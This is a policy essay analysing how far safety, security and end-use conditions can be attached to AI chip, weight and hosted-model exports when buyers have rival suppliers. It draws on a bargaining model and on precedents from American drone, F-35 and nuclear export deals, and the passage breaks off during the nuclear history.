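# Can safety conditions be attached to AI exports when buyers have near-equal alternatives?

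## What an exporter can demand and when a buyer can refuse

An export condition is a term that a seller, or the government that licenses the sale, attaches to a product before it goes abroad. Governments have attached conditions to fighter aircraft, reactor fuel and encryption software, and since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). AI suppliers also sell access to models that stay on their own computers, and some hand over the models themselves, as files of trained parameters called weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, decides which American exports need a licence and on what terms.

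Buyers can often go elsewhere. Huawei and other Chinese firms make AI chips, and Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek publish capable models that anyone can download. An exporter that demands too much loses the sale, and then none of its safety conditions take effect. How much it can demand depends on what the buyer would get from another supplier, how expensive or difficult it would be to switch, and what the other supplier would demand.

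### End-use, security and safety conditions

An end-use condition limits what the buyer may do with the item or who may use it. For example, US law requires the Commerce Secretary to keep a list of foreign persons who threaten national security, and a chip licence could forbid the buyer to let anyone on that list use the chips.

A security condition is a duty to guard the item against theft, unauthorised access or diversion to a user or country that the licence does not cover. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, describes one that BIS wrote into a programme for trusted data-centre operators. Applicants had to be able to verify that their chips had not left the country of destination.

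Safety conditions concern how an AI system behaves or who oversees it. Lennart Heim, an analyst at RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI have argued that countries that want American chips or weights should have to adopt safety and security norms. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) lists AI incident reporting as one pledge Washington might ask for. A supplier can also build a condition into the product, as Anthropic does with the misuse filters on its Claude models.

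Security, end-use and safety conditions burden a buyer in different ways. Most data-centre owners want to prevent theft, so a security condition often requires more of something they would have paid for anyway, unless they mean to resell the chips to a prohibited country. An end-use condition makes the buyer give up any business it rules out. A safety condition mostly benefits people other than the buyer, so the buyer has little reason of its own to bear the expense.

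### What the supplier keeps after the sale

A chip belongs to the buyer once it has shipped. The exporter can withhold future orders and software updates, and its government can prosecute a firm that breaks a licence, but neither step stops a chip that is already running. Burga points out that export law does not make a smuggled chip any less useful.

Engineers can build some of the missing control into the hardware. In delay-based location verification, a trusted server sends a short message to the chip and times the reply. Because signals can travel only so fast, a quick reply proves that the chip is near. The method places a chip within tens to hundreds of miles, and the most advanced chips already have the functions it needs. Other designs would make a chip meter its own use, or slow down unless the exporter renews a licence stored on it, but some of these need years of research before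 they could resist tampering. An owner can avoid the location check by taking the chip offline, but the exporter would notice the missing replies. Faking replies for thousands of chips would probably require extracting a secret key from each one. Burga thinks the location check is good enough for neutral countries but advises against relying on it for sales to China or Russia, whose governments could break it.

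Hosted access gives the supplier far more control, because every request and answer passes through its computers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends that the United States and its partners use this control to restrict who can run which queries, and at what scale. A supplier can tighten the rules from one day to the next, or close the account. It has less control if the servers are abroad. Winter-Levy points out that a host government with physical access could steal the weights or seize the data centre, and notes that Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 without that advantage.

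Weights are the hardest AI export to govern, since a copy works as well as the original and costs almost nothing to make. A supplier that keeps weights in a guarded foreign data centre retains some control as long as the security holds. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has a licence but no practical way to see who follows it. Open-weight models also limit what other suppliers can charge or demand, which is why the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, compared closed models with the best open one.

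### The bargain

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a book prompted by Nazi Germany's trade with its weaker neighbours, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a country gains influence over a trading partner through its ability to stop the trade. That influence grows with how much the partner gains from the trade and how long and painful it would be to find a replacement. Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, argues that the United States has this kind of influence today because of its large market and technological lead, both of which the Trump administration inherited. Economists now treat this influence as a bargaining problem. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) describes power as "a function of the outside option", meaning what a party gets if the talks fail.

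In a simple model, a foreign company already runs American AI chips and must decide whether to accept new conditions on its next order.

- The capability gap, *g*, is how much more the American product is worth to the company than the best alternative, after allowing for price.
- The switching cost, *s*, is what the company would spend on moving, for example by rewriting software and retraining staff.
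- The cost of the conditions, *c*, is what it would lose by complying with them.

If the company accepts, it pays *c*. If it refuses, it gives up *g* and pays *s*. So it accepts as long as

*c* ≤ *g* + *s*

and the right-hand side is the supplier's leverage, the most costly condition it can impose before the buyer prefers to leave. If the rival supplier attaches conditions of its own, costing the buyer *r*, then leaving becomes more expensive and the limit rises:

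*c* ≤ *g* + *s* + *r*

With amounts in millions of dollars over the life of a contract, the limit moves like this:

| Situation | *g* | *s* | *r* | Highest acceptable *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier has a clear lead | 10 | 8 | 0 | 18 |
| The rival almost catches up | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| The rival also attaches conditions | 2 | 8 | 6 | 16 |

The rival's technical progress reduced the supplier's leverage by 8, and the rival's conditions restored 6. That recovery is the argument for shared minimum conditions, terms that all the main suppliers agree to demand so that a buyer cannot avoid them by changing supplier. Such an agreement is hard to keep, because any supplier that quietly drops its conditions becomes more attractive to every buyer.

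Each of these quantities varies by buyer. Winter-Levy notes that a company that trains the largest models may find no substitute for the best chips, while one that only runs finished models can often manage with less. The switching cost can also work against the American supplier. G42, the leading technology company of the United Arab Emirates, reportedly divested from Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment while it sought American chips through a partnership with Microsoft. For a buyer in that position, the limit is *g* minus *s*, and G42's decision to switch anyway suggests that it valued the American product highly.

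Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger have formalized these ideas. In a study of rival great powers, they find that when two powers sell close substitutes, a stronger rival gives the countries both are courting a better outside option, which is the model's shrinking *g*. Their *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026) adds a source of power that the small model leaves out: a dominant country can coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. A buyer that refuses American chip conditions might then also lose access to loans, aircraft parts or a trade deal, and each of those losses raises the limit further, however good the rival's chip may be.

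The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that some suppliers face few rivals because global networks tend to grow a few heavily connected hubs, since each new user gains by joining the hub that others already use. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send payment instructions. It had some 500 member firms in 22 countries in 1977 and served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A state with legal authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state also needs domestic institutions that let it give the order. On the internet, they find, the United States could oblige companies to hand over information but had no comparable means of cutting other countries off.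 States that share hubs may have to act together.

Hosted AI models fit this account well, since a supplier can both monitor users and cut them off. Open weights fit it badly. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no network, and a model file stored on thousands of hard drives is close to that. Chips lie in between, and Chatham House argues that they are becoming a weaker chokepoint as smuggling spreads and developers get more from less hardware. Its leading example is DeepSeek, which built competitive models under US controls. But Chatham House also accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, so the example shows that the gap with US companies has narrowed but not closed.

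### Equal products, cheating and empty threats

A supplier can keep some leverage even when the products become equal. With *g* at zero and *s* at 8, the supplier in the example can still impose conditions costing up to 8. But this leverage may not last, because a buyer that resents the terms can port its software gradually or split its orders between suppliers so that neither can lock it in. Winter-Levy reports that Saudi Arabia, facing restrictions on American chips, increased its joint ventures with Chinese companies such as Alibaba and SenseTime and invested $400 million in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu.

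Some conditions hold even when the exporter has no leverage, because *c* is a net cost. If better locks and access logs cost a data centre 5 and save it 4 in thefts and insurance, the condition costs it only 1. If they save it 6, the owner would install them unasked. Sellers already market one security condition as a feature. In 2016, BIS exempted sensitive data from the ordinary export rules provided that companies encrypted it to a strict standard. Burga reports that all the major American cloud providers now offer services that meet the standard and advertise this to customers. The exemption was part of the reason companies offered the encryption, so the case does not prove that customers would have wanted it anyway.

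A buyer may accept a condition and then break it. Suppose the company in the example, with a gap of 10 and a switching cost of 8, accepts a condition that costs it 9. If a breach has a one-in-four chance of being detected, and the supplier would then cut the company off at a loss of 18, cheating has an expected cost of 4.5, half the cost of complying. The company therefore does better to sign and cheat unless the supplier can detect at least half of all breaches. If the gap falls to 2, the threatened loss falls to 10, and the supplier must detect nine in ten breaches to enforce the same condition. A narrowing gap therefore weakens compliance before it leads buyers to refuse, so a signature becomes weaker evidence that the buyer will comply.

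The three exports differ in how well a supplier can detect a breach and respond to it. With hosted access, the supplier can observe most breaches directly and end the service at once. With chips, detection depends on inspections and on technical measures such as location checks, and the supplier can only threaten to refuse future orders. With open weights, the supplier can detect almost no breaches and has no access to cut off.

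Refusing a sale also hurts the supplier, and the buyer knows it. Suppose a sale would earn 12, and selling without conditions would do harm that the exporting country values at 15. Refusal would be worthwhile if it prevented all of that harm. But if the buyer can get a near-equal product elsewhere, and 10 of the 15 would then happen anyway, refusal prevents only 5 and costs 12. A buyer who can work this out will hold out for an unconditional sale, whatever the exporter threatens. The exporter can make its threat more believable by leaving the decision to someone who does not need the revenue, as happens when a company needs a government licence to export. It may also refuse one buyer at a loss so that others accept its conditions.

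### The foreign availability test in US law

Congress has long told officials to take the buyer's alternatives into account. Under the Export Administration Act as amended in 1988, the government could keep a unilateral national security control on an item only if it found that there was no foreign availability, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which replaced most of that law, is milder. Its statement of policy, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021) title, describes multilateral controls as the most effective and unilateral controls on widely available items as generally less effective. The Act lets the Commerce Secretary put conditions on licences and suspend or revoke them. It also requires the Secretary to set up a process for assessing foreign equivalents, including "a mechanism to address that disparity".

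The working rules are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations. A finding of foreign availability has to satisfy four criteria:

- **Available-in-fact.** The country makes the item itself or can obtain it from a third country.
- **Non-US source.** The supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
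- **Sufficient quantity.** There is enough of the item to make the US control ineffective. For a group of "controlled countries" that includes China, this means enough to meet the country's military needs.
- **Comparable quality.** The item has the characteristics on the US control list and is alike in such respects as function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life.

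An exporter starts the process by filing evidence, such as foreign catalogues, photographs or sales figures. The Secretary decides within four months of opening the assessment. A positive finding leads to removal of the national security control or approval of the licence in question, unless there is a foreign policy reason to deny the licence or the President keeps the control on national security grounds. If the President keeps the control, he or she must negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end the availability, which in the bargaining model means trying to raise *r*.

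Two of the criteria correspond closely to the model. Comparable quality means roughly that *g* is near zero. The definition of available-in-fact accounts for *r* because, for countries outside the controlled group, an item ordinarily does not count as available if the buyer can get it only under a licence from a government that runs its controls cooperatively with Washington. None of the criteria covers the switching cost, so BIS could find that an item has a foreign equivalent even though most existing customers would accept a fair amount of inconvenience to stay with the American one.

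The procedure is also limited to national security controls, and it excludes the encryption products that the government moved from the munitions list to the Commerce list in 1996. As of June 2026, its outdated text still cited the 1979 Act as its authority and counted Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania among the controlled countries.

BIS has used the test on chip-making equipment. In July 2014 SEMI, an association of semiconductor equipment makers, told BIS that China could already get plasma etching tools, which carve circuit patterns into silicon, from a Chinese source. BIS opened an assessment in September and sent officials to China to visit a producer and a factory that was using a Chinese-made tool. In February, BIS reported in the Federal Register (2015) that the Chinese tools met all four criteria and that the control could no longer achieve its purpose. It proposed that the Wassenaar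 Arrangement, the group of governments that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, drop the item from its list. That May, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made etching tools eligible for a licence exception reserved for civil end-users. The Chinese equivalent thus ended the case-by-case licence, but American sellers using the exception still had to apply an end-use condition, though one that was much easier for the buyer to accept.

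### Control, diffusion and leverage

Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed officials, companies and analysts in several countries in late 2024 and sorted their views on American AI exports into three strategies.

Advocates of control would sell the most advanced chips and weights only to a small group of close allies. They expect AI to become decisive within years, and they fear theft, seizure and a race among many countries that leaves no time for careful testing. Their strategy does not require the buyer's consent, but it works only if the buyer lacks a good alternative. In December 2024, Winter-Levy judged that China could not make enough leading-edge chips for itself and was unlikely to export many, but warned that this was temporary.

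Supporters of diffusion want American technology in as many markets as possible, as fast as possible and with few conditions. They argue that switching costs in cloud computing and AI software may make the first country to enter a market hard to displace. They also cite American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign rivals grow. In the model's terms, they forgo conditions today to raise *s* for later. A buyer can foresee this, and may ask what terms it will face once it is locked in.

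A leverage strategy attaches conditions to AI exports country by country. Heim and O'Keefe would limit those conditions to AI security and safety. Others would ask for a break with Huawei, support in United Nations votes, military basing rights or better trade terms. A buyer will accept only a limited total burden, so diplomatic demands leave less room for safety conditions. For example, if a buyer will accept a burden of 10 units and Washington uses 7 on diplomatic concessions, 3 remain for guarding model weights and reporting incidents.

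The strategy also depends on judging American leverage correctly. Winter-Levy writes that officials who underrate it will give away a strategic technology for minor concessions, and that those who overrate it will lose the deal and the market to China. Bargaining also takes time, which makes a deal less attractive to the buyer. Microsoft complained repeatedly about how long the licences for its G42 partnership took, and according to Emirati sources, the Chinese government cited the delays as evidence that the United States was an unreliable partner.

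## Arms exports: armed drones and the F-35

Governments have bargained over conditions on weapons for much longer than over conditions on chips. The United States is the world's largest arms supplier, but its customers can often buy from France, Russia, China, Turkey or Israel instead, and in two cases since 2011 they did. The United States refused to sell armed drones to most countries, and many of them bought Chinese ones. It offered the United Arab Emirates (UAE) the F-35 stealth fighter with conditions attached, and the UAE suspended the talks eleven days after ordering 80 French jets.

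### What a buyer of American weapons signs

The Arms Export Control Act limits what a foreign government may do with American weapons. Permitted purposes include internal security, legitimate self-defence, preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and taking part in regional or collective arrangements consistent with the UN Charter. The buyer needs written American consent before it passes a weapon to anyone else, and it must guard the weapon about as well as American forces would. It must also let American officials observe how it uses the weapons, according to *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter of the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency manual for government-to-government sales. The limits on purpose and retransfer are end-use conditions, and the duty to guard the weapon is a security condition.

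A buyer becomes ineligible for future sales if the President or Congress determines that it has substantially violated its agreement, based on the quantity of weapons involved or the gravity of the consequences. It stays ineligible until the President finds that the violation has stopped and receives assurances that it will not recur. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) pointed out that Washington can also apply pressure more quickly by withholding replacement parts and ammunition, without which an aircraft soon becomes useless. A chip exporter has no equivalent means of pressure, because chips need neither replacement parts nor ammunition.

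### How often officials check

Two programmes monitor compliance. The State Department's Blue Lantern covers weapons that companies export under its licences. Officials may check a buyer before they grant the licence, before the goods leave, or after they arrive. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the programme's latest annual report in *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*:

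| Blue Lantern checks | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks begun | 292 | more than 390 |
| Cases closed | 341 | more than 350 |
| Closed cases with an unfavourable result | more than a third | 27% |
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Order or receipt of goods not confirmed | 10 | 20 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |

These shares do not measure how often American weapons are diverted. The department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to pick out applications for possible checks, so the sample over-represents buyers who already looked doubtful. The most common cause of an unfavourable result was a refusal to cooperate. Officials can respond by denying the licence or removing the party from it, which works best before the goods have shipped.

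The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme monitors arms sold government to government. Staff at each American embassy must make at least one routine check a quarter, usually while visiting a base on other business. Sensitive items such as missiles and night-vision devices get enhanced monitoring, in which inspectors assess the storage site every year and check each item by serial number. One official told auditors that he always checked the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, examined the missile for tampering. In fiscal 2020 the programme made more than 2,000 physical security checks covering more than 217,000 items, according to the National Law Review's *Golden Sentry Program Report FY2020*.

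War makes this monitoring much harder. *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025) reports an inspector general's audit which found that in November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the enhanced-monitoring items it had supplied to Israel, down from 69% before the war in Gaza. Investigators blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. In Ukraine, the share of such items with overdue inventories fell from 60% in June 2023 to 12% in May 2024 (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2024), partly because Ukraine was allowed to report its own inventories. American officials therefore now rely more on Ukraine's own reports.

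### Yemen

In 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia, with the UAE as its other main member, began a military campaign in Yemen against the Houthis, a movement backed by Iran. The United States administered at least $54.6 billion in military support to the two countries from fiscal 2015 to 2021, most of it sales of weapons and services. A UN investigative team published detailed accounts of dozens of coalition air strikes that killed or injured civilians, including people at weddings, at funerals and in hospitals.

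The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whether Washington had enforced its conditions. GAO's *State and DOD Need Better Information on Civilian Impacts* (2022) concluded that the Pentagon had not reported any possible misuse of these weapons in Yemen, and that the State Department could not show it had investigated any. Pentagon officials told GAO they had no way to track how partners use what they buy, and that the Golden Sentry monitoring program was not designed to do so. The American training mission in Saudi Arabia, which handled most of the sales there, generally did not consider how earlier weapons had been used when it prepared new sales. Neither department had defined "misuse", and officials in both said a strike that harmed civilians would not necessarily count.

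The State Department disputed GAO's overall conclusion and supplied documents about its oversight, according to WTOP's *No sign US tracked if its aid was used in Yemen attacks* (2022), but GAO did not change its finding. The department had paused two munitions sales to Saudi Arabia because of civilian harm, and it approved air-to-air missiles in 2021 on the ground that Saudi Arabia would use them only for defence against aerial attack. Officials could make these decisions about new sales without knowing which bomb had hit which building.

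Officials did investigate reports that the UAE had given American armoured vehicles to partners in Yemen without consent, and that Saudi Arabia had lost control of two anti-tank missiles after dropping them by air. An inspector can look for a missing vehicle or read a serial number in a warehouse. But to judge whether a bomb served a permitted purpose, officials would need to know who chose the target and what that person knew at the time, and a government at war has little reason to tell them.

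Penalties are rare even when officials detect a problem. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) reports that the Pentagon was tracking 158 possible violations worldwide as of February 2025, while the State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. The auditors chose 12 incidents to study closely and found that American officials approved at least $46 billion in new sales to the 12 countries involved while the incidents were under investigation. A Pentagon official said some embassy staff avoided reporting poorly secured night-vision devices because they feared harming relations with the host country.

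In at least one case, the State Department punished a country after confirming an unauthorised transfer, pausing security assistance and redirecting millions of dollars it had planned to spend there. When another country moved American fighter jets to bases that the United States had not approved, the department recorded a security violation and wrote to that country's government.

A buyer who expects this pattern gives up little by signing an American end-use condition, so a long list of signed agreements is poor evidence that the United States has strong leverage over how buyers use the weapons.

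### A refusal instead of a condition

For most of the 2010s, US export policy was much stricter on large armed drones than on bombs. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement the United States signed in 1987 that now has 35 member countries, aims to limit the spread of long-range missiles. Its Category I covers cruise missiles and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members are supposed to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to exports of them. The American Predator and Reaper drones fell under this rule, although they return to base and behave more like aircraft than missiles.

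The presumption kept many friendly governments from buying. The UAE and several Eastern European countries struggled to get the best American drones, according to the Reuters report *US reinterprets arms control pact* (Al-Monitor, 2025). France and Italy could buy the MQ-9 Reaper only without weapons, according to Lawfare's *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones*. Countries that wanted armed drones had little to lose by buying elsewhere, since hardly any of them had American ones to replace.

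China filled the gap, mainly with its Wing Loong and CH-4 families of drones. Over about a decade it delivered 220 drones to 16 countries, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count cited in the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*. The Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) lists about 18 customers, the most important being Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt. Turkey also became a supplier with its smaller TB2, which carries far less than 500 kilograms and so is not subject to the presumption of denial. Turkish drones helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

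China also placed no restrictions on how buyers used its drones, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote in 2018, whereas American buyers had to accept international law and further American rules. The Obama administration tried to close this gap in 2016 by proposing international standards for drone exports. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *The world may soon be awash in advanced lethal drones*, 53 countries supported the idea and agreed to start discussions, but the discussions produced nothing and China never joined them. Even if the other countries had agreed on minimum conditions, buyers could have avoided them by ordering a Wing Loong from China.

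Washington then loosened its own policy in stages. In March 2018 the Trump administration proposed that the regime relax its treatment of slower drones. The regime did not adopt the change, and in July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat selected drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, which carries no strong presumption of denial. The Biden administration kept this policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone requests case by case, much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft.

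The 2025 change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s, which it had requested that spring. An American official told Reuters that the aim was to stop "ceding that space to Turkey and China" (DroneXL, *U.S. reopens Reaper exports*, 2025). The department kept its vetting of end use and human rights. Chinese and Turkish competition had thus weakened the American refusal to sell, but the conditions of an ordinary arms sale still applied.

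### Who got armed drones

The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann measured the effect of China's entry into the armed drone market in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020). Only three countries had armed drones before 2011: the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. Another 18 obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, while the United States exported armed drones to just one country in those years. Few of China's customers were democracies. China is not a formal member of the missile regime, though it says that it follows the guidelines and that the drones it exports fall just below Category I.

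*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) examines which countries pursued armed drones and which obtained them between 1994 and 2019. From 1994 to 2010, a country's type of government made no significant difference. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely than democracies to do both. The study attributes the change to China, which made armed drones easier to get, mainly for governments that had trouble buying them elsewhere. It also finds that states seeking status were more likely to pursue drones, so terrorism and other threats do not explain all of the demand.

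The timing and direction of the change both fit this explanation. A general improvement in drone technology would have raised demand among democracies too. But after 2011, wars in Syria, Libya, Yemen and Iraq also drew in several non-democratic governments and gave them new reasons to want armed drones. Comparing the years before and after one event cannot fully separate the effect of greater supply from that of greater need.

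The number of new owners is harder to dispute, and it would have been much smaller if the American refusal had kept drones out of these countries. *Proliferated Drones*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also concluded that American export limits had not significantly slowed the spread, because buyers could go to China or Israel. The refusal did keep American drones out of wars that Washington might have regretted supplying, but it also meant that Saudi Arabia, the UAE and others flew armed drones without any American conditions.

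### The F-35 and the Rafale

The F-35 had no Chinese equivalent on the market when the UAE sought it. Israel was the only Middle Eastern country flying it, and American law requires Washington to preserve Israel's military advantage in the region. The sale became possible only after the UAE signed the Abraham Accords with Israel in 2020. The package, worth up to $23.37 billion, included 50 F-35As, up to 18 MQ-9B drones and $10 billion of munitions, according to The War Zone's *UAE F-35 stealth fighter deal hangs by a thread*.

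The UAE Embassy reports in *The UAE and the F-35* that the two governments finalised letters of agreement on costs, specifications and delivery dates in January 2021, and that the new Biden administration confirmed in April that the sale would proceed. American officials then pressed for assurances about security, and the sale stalled. They worried about the UAE's ties to China, including Huawei's equipment in its telephone network, an issue that returned when the Emirati company G42 sought American AI chips. The UAE also owned Russian air defences and Chinese Wing Loong II drones. Washington had suspended Turkey, a NATO ally, from the F-35 programme in 2019 for accepting Russian S-400 missiles.

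On 3 December 2021 the UAE ordered 80 Rafale fighters from the French company Dassault. The State Department said the same day that it remained committed to the F-35 sale, but wanted a clear understanding of Emirati "obligations and actions before, during, and after delivery". On 14 December the UAE suspended the F-35 talks. An Emirati official cited technical requirements, "sovereign operational restrictions" and a cost-benefit analysis, but added that the United States was still the UAE's preferred provider of advanced equipment, as SpaceWar reported. The Pentagon replied that its end-user requirements were not negotiable, according to Defense Mirror's *UAE Freezes F-35 Purchase Talks, Washington Says End-user Requirements Nonnegotiable* (2021).

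The Rafale was not a near-equal of the F-35. The UAE ordered the new F4 version, a capable multi-role fighter with an improved radar, but it lacks the F-35's stealth design. The Pentagon's notice to Congress described the F-35 package as a significant increase in capability that would "alter the regional military balance". The UAE did not treat the two aircraft as substitutes either. Times Aerospace's *Rafale just the ticket* explains that the Rafales were to replace the country's ageing French Mirages, while the F-35 was to add an ability the air force lacked. The head of the Emirati air force called the Rafale order "complementary" the day after it became public.

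When the UAE suspended the talks, its best alternative to the F-35 was to replace its old Mirages with new Rafales and go without a stealth fighter. The capability gap was wide and no rival offered an equivalent, yet the UAE still found the American terms unacceptable, at least for the moment. Some analysts saw the suspension as a bargaining tactic, and The Soufan Center (2021), a security research group, suggested that the UAE might have finalised the Rafale deal partly to gain leverage over Washington. The day after the suspension, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that the United States was still ready to proceed if the Emiratis were.

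If the suspension was a tactic, it had not worked by May 2024, when the UAE's prospects of getting the aircraft were still languishing (Gosselin-Malo, 2024, *Emirati F-35 prospects languish amid high-stakes Chinese, US courting*). That April, Abu Dhabi had sent defence officials to both Beijing and Washington within a few weeks.

Saudi Arabia has since moved ahead of the Emirates. On 18 September 2026 the United States approved the sale of 48 F-35s to the kingdom for $24.3 billion, according to Gulf News' *US approves sale of 48 F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia*. The kingdom was then under Houthi attack, and the sale still required the approval of Congress, according to The National's *Trump administration clears way for sale of F-35 fighter jets* (2026). Approval is an early stage, and the Emirati deal stopped even after it had passed Congress and produced signed letters. Saudi Arabia is also an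 important customer for Chinese drones, so its purchase may raise the same American worries about Chinese access to the aircraft.

### Were price and politics the real reasons?

A sceptic could accept all of these events and still deny that American terms caused them. Buyers might have chosen Chinese drones because they were cheaper, and French jets because France had courted the UAE for years. If so, the buyers were using the conditions as an excuse, and would have made the same choices under looser ones.

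The Rafale order supports much of this objection. Dassault had been trying to sell the aircraft to the UAE since the mid-1990s. A deal for about 60 seemed close in 2011, until the crown prince publicly rejected its "uncompetitive and unworkable commercial terms". France then spent a decade on exercises and visits, and stationed Rafales in the country. The purchase met a separate need, replacing the UAE's Mirages, and came before the F-35 talks stopped. American conditions probably had little to do with the choice of a French aircraft, though they may have affected the timing. Dassault did present independence as a selling point, promising the UAE a tool for "guaranteeing sovereignty and operational independence" in its *Historical contract for the acquisition of 80 Rafale F4* (2021).

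Price does not explain the suspension of the F-35 talks well. Without munitions, the American package came to about $13.4 billion, or at most $267 million per F-35 even if none of that money was for the drones. The Rafale contract came to between $198 million and $225 million per aircraft, depending on the published total used. The comparison is rough because the packages contain different weapons and services, but it does not show that the Rafale was cheap enough to decide the question. Cost was also only one of the Emiratis' three reasons. Another was the operational restrictions, and the Pentagon's insistence on its end-user requirements confirms that the two sides disagreed about them. Al-Monitor's *UAE suspends F-35 talks over US security demands* (2021) likewise attributed the suspension to Washington's conditions for securing the technology.

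Politics played a part, but it is hard to separate from the conditions. If Washington asks a buyer to keep a Chinese company away from an aircraft's secrets, it is imposing a security condition and also asking the buyer to take sides. A government that wants good relations with both countries may find taking sides much harder to accept than a requirement for guards and fences.

The best evidence that buyers did not choose Chinese drones mainly for their price is that they later returned to seek American ones. The UAE already had Wing Loong IIs when it sought up to 18 MQ-9Bs in the 2020 package. Saudi Arabia, one of China's main drone customers, asked for more than 100 MQ-9s in 2025. Chinese drones were evidently good enough to buy when Washington refused to sell, but not good enough to end demand for MQ-9s. Political loyalty to Beijing does not explain the purchases either, since Pakistan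 is the only one of China's drone customers that is a major importer of Chinese arms in general.

Most of the drone buyers never had an American offer to reject, so their choices are better evidence about the effects of refusing to sell than about the effects of attaching conditions. Saudi Arabia asked for the MQ-9 knowing that an American sale brings end-use terms, which suggests that it would have accepted them even with a Chinese alternative available. After Yemen, it also had reason to think that the terms would constrain it little. The F-35 terms could have restricted how the UAE operated the aircraft and whom it dealt with, and American officials gave every sign that they would enforce them. The UAE found these strict terms unacceptable even though it had no equal substitute, whereas Saudi Arabia seems to have been willing to accept weakly monitored ones when it did have an alternative.

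### When arms buy influence

Two cases cannot show how often an arms supplier gets its way. Sislin (1994), in *Arms as Influence*, collected 191 attempts by the United States between 1950 and 1992 to use arms transfers to make a recipient comply with its wishes. He classed each attempt as a success or a failure and tested sixteen possible explanations with a logit model, a statistical method that estimates how each factor changes the odds of success. Attempts were more likely to succeed under these conditions:

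- Washington used promises or rewards.
- It sought to change the recipient's foreign policy.
- The recipient had a civilian government.
- The United States supplied a larger share of the recipient's arms.
- The attempt took place in the first half of the Cold War, when the United States was generally more powerful.

The result for the share of arms is what the bargaining model predicts. A country that gets most of its weapons from the United States has American-trained pilots and American spare parts, and would need years to switch suppliers. But the causation could also run the other way, because governments that already agree with Washington tend to buy more from it. Officials also choose when to apply pressure and presumably avoid cases that look hopeless, so the recorded attempts may have had better prospects than attempts that were never made.

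Sislin's successes also differ from compliance with an end-use condition, because a recipient that changes a vote or signs a treaty has met the American demand in public, while a promise about bombs has to hold for as long as the bombs last. His finding that American pressure has tended to work better on foreign policy than on domestic matters is still relevant to the F-35 dispute, since the UAE's choice of telephone equipment was a domestic matter. The UAE had also bought its fighters from both the United States and France since the 1990s, so neither supplier could ground its whole air force.

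## Nuclear exports: the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Gulf agreements

Drone exporters never agreed on common conditions, so buyers who disliked the American ones could order from China. In 1975, however, the United States, the Soviet Union and five other nuclear exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members promise to attach the same basic conditions to their exports. The United States has sometimes asked buyers for more than this shared minimum. India refused in the late 1970s, the UAE accepted in 2009, and Saudi Arabia held out until the United States settled for less in 2026.

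The two technologies that matter most to the Group are enrichment and reprocessing. A bomb needs either plutonium or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment plants raise that share, and the same machines can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Reactors produce plutonium inside their fuel, and reprocessing plants separate it out. A country that has power reactors but neither kind of plant has no practical way to make bomb material, so exporters are far more careful with these two technologies than with reactors.

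### How India got its plutonium

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a programme that offered countries nuclear help if they gave up the bomb. Moscow soon started a similar one. In *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, Colgan and Miller (2019) argue that both programmes arose because each superpower could unsettle the other's allies. Soviet attempts to shame Washington pushed it to share technology, which it hoped would keep its clients loyal and attract new ones. Moscow then tried to outbid the American programme. In 1957 the two governments together created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because nuclear sharing threatened the dominance of both over their own allies. On this account, rivals can agree on export conditions as long as each has reason to fear what its own customers might do.

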